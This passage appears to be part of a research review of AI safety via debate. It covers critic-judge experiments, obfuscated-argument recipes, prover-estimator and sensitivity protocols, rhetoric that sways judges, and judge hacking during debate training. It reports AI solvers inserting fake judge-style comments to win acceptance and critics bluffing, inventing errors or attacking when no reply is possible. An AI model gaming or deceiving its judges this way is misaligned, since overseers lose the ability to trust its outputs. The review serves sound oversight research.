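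The comparison shows that the critic is better at checking than at solving, but the judge also checks, so the critic has to be better at checking than the judge. Suppose a critic solves 65% of problems and checks solutions with 80% accuracy. If the judge solves 50% but also checks with 80% accuracy, the critic adds little unless the two make different mistakes. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's in one and less than a point above it in the other. In the three pairs where debate succeeded, the critic was clearly better.

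This critic-judge gap resembles the gap between a lone correct member and the rest of the group. However good a member is, she can't improve the group's answer if the others already know what she knows.

Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must also treat the critic's statement as a claim to check instead of as testimony to summarise. In one failure, a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge could have confirmed it by following a few lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table of checks that included a special case for 0 that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

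The evidence for this second condition is weaker than the table makes it look. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough to prevent the gains. Those pairs also had less capable models. And although the judges in them checked far less once a critic was present, their macro-F1 barely changed, which is odd if checking matters so much. Elasky and colleagues themselves warn that five pairs can support a hypothesis but can't establish a law. (The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better after consultancy.)

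We also can't easily tell how much the successful judges recognised for themselves. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as we would expect if they had copied its verdicts. The high rates of checking suggest that they didn't. But a judge who checks well should also catch some of the critic's mistakes, and so score higher than the critic. One explanation for why these judges didn't is that the critic's mistakes were mostly failures to notice a flaw, which gave the judges nothing specific to check.

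A better test would be to instruct some critics to argue for the wrong verdict, because only a judge who copies the critics without checking their arguments would follow them. The critics in this experiment chose their own side and rarely invented objections, so a judge who trusted them was usually right, but trusting a debater trained only to win would be less safe.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the experiments on human groups, where talking convinced far more people than a single argument did, but group members can ask about whatever they don't understand, and these judges couldn't. A critic who has already pointed to the failing input may also have little to add.

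### Checking only some of the claims

A judge will rarely have time to check every claim, and checking only a few can easily miss a false one. Suppose the false side makes ten claims, nine true and one false, and the judge checks two at random. She finds the false one 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, both claims are true, as they always would be if she checked the honest side.

If she started at even odds, two successful checks should raise her confidence in that side to

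0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

A judge who finds that everything she checked was right will probably become much more than 56% confident, and she would then have been better off not checking. Even 56% is too high if she checks the claims the debater emphasises, because a dishonest debater can make sure that those are true, so she learns nothing by checking them.

The judge in the tree example did much the same when it had no critic. It correctly found that every sample input it tried worked, but those checks did not test for the flaw.

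The answer to a check can also mislead the judge. Suppose the judge can't read a story but can ask a program whether the story says that the captain travelled alone. If the program returns "no", the story may say that she had company, or it may not mention it. A judge who misses the difference could decide against an honest debater who merely added a harmless detail.

An honest opponent can solve much of this problem by telling the judge which claim to check. A single check then exposes the false claim, whereas two random checks would find it only 20% of the time. But the judge still has to see that this claim matters more than the nine true ones, and the other debater will say it doesn't.

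Telling the judge to be more suspicious is not a good substitute. Elasky and colleagues report that their original prompt, which encouraged scepticism, made one judge reject many more correct solutions without making its approvals much more reliable.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most debate experiments score only the judge's verdict. A judge who rejects a flawed proof gets full marks even if she objected to a valid step and missed the real error. This might not matter on the questions in the experiment, but whatever led her to the right verdict may not work on harder ones.

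*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of test questions that separates the two. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed that some solutions are correct and recorded the error in most of the flawed ones. A model has to determine whether a solution is flawed and, if it is, identify the error that the expert found.

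Some of the programming questions show the model a program and an argument about it that has the right conclusion but the wrong reasoning. For example, the program might fail, but the loop blamed in the argument works and the fault is elsewhere. The model has to explain what is wrong with the argument. A debate judge may well face such arguments, because even a debater defending the true answer is rewarded for whatever persuades the judge.

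Recchia and colleagues also point out two possible causes when judges become less accurate on harder questions. The judges may be making more random mistakes, or the debaters may have found that specious arguments work better than true ones. In the toy model, the gap between the true and false cases has either shrunk towards zero or, much worse, become negative. We may not be able to tell which has happened from the judges' verdicts alone, at least while accuracy is above 50%. Comparing the flaws that debaters allege with those that experts found would help, because it would show whether debaters are winning with real objections.

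This approach has its own weakness because it depends on judging whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Recchia and colleagues had a Claude model make that judgement. The model's mistakes would affect the scores, though comparing two descriptions is much easier than finding the error.

Finding a real error in a solution doesn't always settle whether its final answer is correct either. In trial debates about mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues saw models reach correct final answers through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A judge who rejects such an answer because a critic correctly identified a bad step makes a mistake. Elasky and colleagues propose grading each part of a solution separately, so that an objection to one step counts only against that step.

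## Whether the honest side can show its answer in time

Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition is that somebody has the ability, motivation and time to make a good argument, because a judge can't recognise one that is never made. In human groups, this condition often fails for lack of motivation, because people who are right but unsure may not press their case. In AI debate, it is more likely to fail for lack of ability or time. For example, a debater may know that a long argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

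### Right but unsure

Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, had pairs of people agree on answers to easy mathematics questions. The pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where that member was right and in 7 of the 12 where that member was wrong.

Being right clearly helped, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. But easy mathematics should be the best case for demonstration, and confidence still won more often than not when it pointed the wrong way. (Twelve cases are very few. The true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 85%, and some of the less confident partners may have been wrong too.)

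Psychologists usually attribute groups' success on such questions to correct members showing the others how to solve them. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies had watched groups closely enough to see whether this happens. They also found that when only one member has solved the problem and is unsure, that member tends to keep quiet, which suggests that correct members often don't show the others their solution.

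Following the more confident person is still a sensible rule among people who want the same thing. Asher Koriat (2012) paired people without letting them talk and took the more confident member's answer. On questions that most people get right, this beat the more accurate member of the pair. On questions that most people get wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor most needs help, it backfired because people also felt sure of the popular wrong answer.

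Confidence-weighted voting extends the idea to larger groups. A member with confidence p gets a vote of weight ln(p/(1 − p)), so one person who is 90% sure (2.20) outvotes two who are 70% sure (0.85 each). This works well if members judge independently and are right as often as their confidence implies, but debaters trained to win will sound sure of either answer.

### What turns and assigned sides can't fix

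Assigned sides and equal turns keep a truthful debater from staying silent, but they don't guarantee that she can use her turn well. *Writeup* describes debates about short, tricky physics questions that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, didn't work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones, and the honest side couldn't keep the discussion on the weak part of the argument.

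Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debaters choose one disputed claim and argue only about that, then one disputed part of it, and so on. This revealed a problem with ambiguity. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was attacked, and it was difficult to expose the switch in 250 characters.

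Their remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy of an AI system is easy, but the human debaters had to approximate this by replaying parts of the debate.

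### Following a single disputed step

Narrowing the dispute also saves time, because the judge never has to see the whole proof. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The judge confirms that these add up to her total. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to the upper half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

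The judge has done some additions and one primality test, whereas a full count would have required testing a million numbers. Alice would have done better to tell the truth, because Bob would then have had no false half to point to.

The 2018 complexity result generalises this. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can answer only questions it can solve itself. With one debater, it can also answer questions whose proposed solutions it can check. With two, Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob, and each further round adds another layer of reply and counter-reply. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer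 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates before people. In the prime example, Bob's part implicitly relies on the assumption about computing power, because he has to know which half is wrong and so more or less has to count the primes himself.

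### How little the judge has to read

Under the same assumption, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to read. They measure this in bits, each a single yes-or-no piece of information, and call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity.

In their simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, then reads that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, the number of bits is at most

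log₂(s) + 3

So 13 bits are enough for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that every problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. (The exact class is slightly larger than PSPACE, because it allows the judge some fixed advice for each input length.)

Their practical summary is a little too optimistic. They say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but the formula depends on the number of steps. It gives 43 queries if the computation takes a million squared steps and 63 if it takes a million cubed, which are still tiny numbers. The number of queries can't fall much below 20 if every input bit might matter, because 20 yes-or-no answers can lead the judge to only about a million different bits.

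Reading a bit also takes much less work than making a human judgement. Checking that an elementary step follows from two inputs is mechanical, while deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw could take a day. The result shows that the judge's reading time needn't be the bottleneck, provided Bob always knows which step to name.

### When neither side can find the mistake

The honest debater may not know where the opposing argument goes wrong. In one of the physics debates, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both streams must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one stream would go farther, using the principle that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but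 as the honest debater she couldn't say where.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the effort available. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

They also gave a recipe for making such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

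- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. Nobody in the debate knows whether A is true. She can split each assertion again similarly, using a new uncertain statement each time, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

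Suppose one of 1,000 steps is flawed and the judge has time to examine 20. If the honest debater can't say where to look, she has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If she finds no flaw in those 20 steps, her confidence in the argument should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. She would need to examine 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If the honest debater knew which step was flawed, he could identify it for her with about ten bits of information.

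The prospects are much better when a false conclusion needs many errors to support it:

| Flawed steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest physics arguments as trees of claims, and the trees had more than 20 claims when most branches were still unfinished. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

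The honest debater could complain that the opponent has chosen an approach in which mistakes are easy to hide, and sometimes that will work. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no publicly known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some point and none above it, and the honest debater can't tell which claim is false. If the number were 8,633, he could just give the factors, 89 and 97. With the larger number, he can at least explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors, and Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this case to defeat debate in practice.

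Physics was harder because experts often trust an approach from long experience with similar problems, which a layperson cannot check. The expert's actual reason may be short, but an argument that a layperson could follow step by step would be enormous and wouldn't particularly help the expert find errors. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

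Their evidence comes from a small number of debates by people who were looking for weaknesses, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws. Still, the same arithmetic applies to questions outside physics. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would need many flaws to be wrong.

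### Writing everything out

One way to cope with this limit is to make Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, call their version doubly efficient because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as the judge's. In the simplest case it works like this:

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question.
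2. Alice carries it out and writes down every step.
3. Bob goes through the steps and either accepts them all or names one that he thinks is wrong.
4. The judge examines only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

With 1,000 steps, Bob checks all 1,000 and the judge checks one. Bob can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument because every step is written out in a form he can assess. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power and the honest side doesn't, but it assumes that the debaters can predict what a careful person would say about any step.

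Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for steps that people judge differently. In their example, Alice wants to leave a study out of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She objects to the study's methods and estimates that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. A random draw with those odds then decides whether the review treats the study as flawed. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number to the draw, so neither can control the result. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

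"Close enough" is risky when small errors add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgements all support it. If each has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the conclusion holds only 37% of the time. Alice could make it look certain by overstating each probability by 0.1 percentage points, and an ordinary sample of raters would not reveal the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the procedure has a small Lipschitz constant K, which means that if no single judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. In this example, K would have to be more than 600.

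Under this assumption, the number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument is. With K = 1, though, the published protocol has raters assess the disputed step about 20 million times. Proofs of this kind often use far larger numbers than practice would require, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different numbers, so the figure mainly shows that a constant number of judgements can still be large.

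The bigger burden falls on Alice. To defend a large program, she would need to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI system's own computation can be short while the version that a person could judge is far too long for the system to write out. The debaters can then explore only parts of that version, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

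Doubly-efficient debate still needs a Bob who is able and willing to find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether we can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and develops methods for a single system to prove its answer to a weaker judge.

### Making the prover find the doubtful step

Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring only part of the argument, but changes who has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Alice the role of prover and Bob the role of estimator:

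1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities imply a correction in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
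5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice also gets an initial reward that is larger on average the more Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

This helps with the earlier argument that has one unknown flaw in 1,000 steps, treated here as a single round for simplicity. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. On those estimates, the conclusion is certainly false. Alice then has to show that Bob is wrong about something. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the step she picks is almost certainly true. Bob's estimate for that step is then off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so her reward is small. Alice therefore loses when nobody can find the flaw, whereas in the older kind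 of debate Bob lost.

But Bob can say the same about an honest argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. Alice again can't find a step on which he is more than slightly wrong, so she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if doubts of at most ε about each subclaim can't produce a doubt of more than ρ × ε about the conclusion.

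A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has ρ = 1,000, because a doubt of 0.1% about each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Overturning it would take at least 10 errors among those 40. To claim that it is false, Bob must give the supporting studies an average chance of error of at least 25% (10/40), so ρ is 4. If the studies are sound, Alice can pick one and show that Bob's estimate was badly wrong.

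The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim she introduces. If she can't, or if she has no stable argument, the method will reject some true answers. A dishonest prover should still fail on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

Bob constructs his estimates by simulating Alice's strategy many times and adjusting them until she can't, on average, tell them from the truth. The proven bound on his effort includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so by this bound nobody could handle the 60 studies in one round. The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims it is 1/4,096, and Bob's effort grows with the square of the precision needed to detect it.

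Two further limitations matter for training. Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has settled on, but both strategies keep changing during training. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, so it allows failures on particular ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

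### Rejecting fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then produced a simpler protocol that avoids both limitations. In the version Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, measured by fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A person judges the last claim they reach.

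In the example of the drug, Alice says that 40 of the 60 studies support her. If her conclusion is false, at least 10 of those 40 don't, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of them. He doesn't need to know which they are. In general, his chance of reaching a false claim at each level is at least 1/ρ, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least

1/ρ^d

Suppose there are three levels, and every claim rests on 60 subclaims in this way. The chance of catching a lie is then at least 1 in 64 per run. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer, and 191 runs catch a lie at least 95% of the time. Each run uses one human judgement, so this takes 191 judgements, while checking everything would take 216,000.

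Li and colleagues proved that telling the truth is each side's best policy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. Alice must still be able to answer her own subclaims, and everyone must agree in advance on how subclaims settle a claim. This agreement is Laughlin and Ellis's first condition. A debater who objects that some studies should count for more than others is disputing how subclaims settle a claim, and Bob's sampling can't resolve that dispute.

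They also proved that, under their assumptions, no other rules can do much better. If an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a lie reliably takes a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d, even when Bob is honest and works with the judge. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which one can consult but not look inside. The limit includes Bob's own consultations, so he could beat it if he had another way of knowing where the flaw is.

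Some important work is fragile by nature. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras began their 2023 paper with legal contracts, in which a single misplaced comma has cost companies millions. A contract is safe only if every clause is safe, so its sensitivity is as high as the number of clauses. Random sampling would probably miss the comma, so somebody on the honest side has to read the whole contract.

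## When a false argument is as convincing as a true one

Most evidence that correct members win arguments comes from groups in which the people with wrong answers sincerely believed them. But a trained debater may have tried thousands of defenses of a false answer and kept those that worked.

Research on human groups may therefore overstate the truthful debater's advantage. But training makes the truthful debater more persuasive too, so whether the advantage shrinks depends on which side gains more.

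### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far presentation alone can move a judge. They had language models write debates about four detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the scene, made its accusation and answered its opponent, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

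They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known bias in human judgement, changing things like style and emphasis. They used four types of change, sometimes on the truthful side and sometimes on the other, to make 64 rewritten debates in addition to the 4 originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges were therefore about 17 points more accurate when the truthful side used it than when the false side did. No single type of change had a statistically significant effect, but only about 80 people saw each type, and the four estimates were similar (7.1 to 11.1 points). The study is therefore decent evidence that presentation affects verdicts, though it provides little basis for judging which type of change matters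 most.

The effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out what the other side was doing, which is the main protection that debate offers. They never let both sides use the rhetoric at once, and if both did, the effects might largely cancel. But the effect could also be larger, because the models were following instructions, and a debater trained on real verdicts could find stronger rhetoric.

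The judges did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Either way, the false accusation was about as convincing as the true one before anyone added rhetoric. Presentation should matter less when the true argument is clearly stronger. In the toy model of relative strength, a change in presentation that shifts accuracy by 8.6 points in an even contest would lower it only from 92% to about 88%.

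Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. This is consistent with the idea that demonstrability protects judges, because a boot that fits a footprint is closer to a demonstration than a grudge is. But the finding is tentative, because only 242 people gave explanations, they did so after deciding, and the physical evidence may have been clearest in the easiest stories.

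Judges who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%). Perhaps noticing the rhetoric made them more careful. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it.

### More persuasive than experts

AI systems can now argue for a false answer more persuasively than human experts can. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

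The question of whether to give money to a charity has no demonstrable answer, so the donations show how persuasive the systems are, not whether they can make a false answer beat a true one. But the result weakens the reassurance from human experiments, because an AI system may convince people of a false answer even when a person arguing for it fails.

### Trusting the system under supervision

A false answer can also be convincing because people trust the system that gives it. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, they gave a first opinion, saw the answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to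 research.

The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was right 75% of the time, so people would have done as well by accepting every answer without doing the roughly 16 hours of research.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. It rose less than when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But someone who starts with a reasonable level of trust and weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model. They seem to have counted this as support, although a layperson can easily miss the relevant rule of evidence law in 20 minutes.

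Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. They suspect that on factual questions many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of all questions and 70% of those she doesn't know. Together they score 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%, without her catching any of the model's errors. People who ended up right took fewer turns in the conversation (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong), which fits this explanation. But harder questions might also lead to longer conversations, so the difference isn't conclusive.

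None of these experiments tested a debate with several turns, in which an opponent would supply what the freelancers failed to find. But a biased judge might not be persuaded. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected many more of their human judges' beliefs than it reversed. Their AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did worse. When they gave it a false general belief, its accuracy on specific claims was 13% before a debate and 8% afterwards. With a true belief, it went from 91% to 93%. A single consultant changed its accuracy more in both cases, from 11% to 21% with the false belief and from 92% to 75% with the true one. The instructions may partly explain why debate changed the judge's answers so little, since they told it both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard strong reasons.

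### What training does to the judge

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It is the main risk of using debate for training, because training rewards whatever wins. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem in models that learn from their own verdicts without reference answers.

An early test of debate training had encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the reading questions about stories the judge couldn't see, and found that judges became more accurate. As in the earlier experiments on those stories, the judge could learn a lot from either side.

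Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage by using mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge saw only the solution in one set of runs and also saw a critic's objections in another. For comparison, they trained the solver by checking its answers directly, which is impossible on the tasks that debate is meant for.

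| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking the answer (one run) | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and answer checking, though that gap was less than five points. After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone even as rewards kept rising, but stayed near its peak with a critic. This matters more than the two-point difference because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

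The judge also stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured its reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts all of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.76. If the solver learns to get 20 wrong solutions accepted, the MCC falls to 0.51.

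When there was only a judge, the solver learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This didn't happen with a critic present, although the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems and almost stopped conceding that a solution was right.

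Slower learning may explain some of the delay. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so both progress and exploitation should take longer. A judge-only run at the same low learning rate would show how much the critic contributed. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy held even though neither player was clearly improving after about 40% of training.

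### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will hack the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

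Two of their other results suggest this is because a critic can learn to recognize correct solutions and still have trouble convincing the judge. They trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdicts, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

They also found that success with the judge carried over to new problems more readily than success with answer checking did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This may put the truthful side at a lasting disadvantage, because it needs a new proof for each problem, while a trick that works on one problem tends to work on the next.

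Training overrode an instruction for the solver to give wrong answers, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when the critic was instructed to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, it invented errors and the judge accepted them. Training didn't correct this, though the solver's accuracy still improved.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a solver and a critic in much the same way. With a weak judge, the solver improved more than it did without a critic. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

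The solver probably kept improving under such a judge because training compared several attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. A hacked judge can therefore still be useful for training a solver, even though its verdict on any single solution is nearly worthless.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, avoided the cost of training by selecting among samples. For each of 28 questions they generated 50 solutions, with 50 critiques of each, and had a judge score every pair. They could then calculate what would happen if a debater drew n samples and used the one that did best with the judge. Among N samples ranked from worst to best, the chance of using the one with rank r is

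(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1 and an 18% chance at n = 10. If accuracy falls as n rises, the judge is rewarding qualities other than correctness.

On programming problems, false arguments were as convincing as true ones when the judge worked alone, and adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference to the solver's accuracy, and an ordinary critic simply told to find flaws seemed to do as well. Letting the solver give a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

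| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, without reasoning |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs |
| Pressure to win | Training, several runs | Training, one run per design | Selection among samples |
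| Solver with a critic | More accurate for longer | More accurate than with the weak judge alone | Usually more accurate |
| Judge with a critic | Reliable for longer | Rejected more correct solutions | Harder for the solver to exploit |

Kenton and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems and judge solutions to them, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. Wells and colleagues blame their own rules, which always rewarded the critic for attacking and always let it speak last.

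The rules can't be the full explanation, since the critic in the main Gemini experiment also gained by attacking and spoke last. The strength of the judge and the length of the critiques probably mattered too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic started to bluff and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, but it hadn't helped the stronger one. The critics in the Qwen experiment could also write several times as much as the Gemini critics, and the Gemini critic exploited its judge when it had no word limit.

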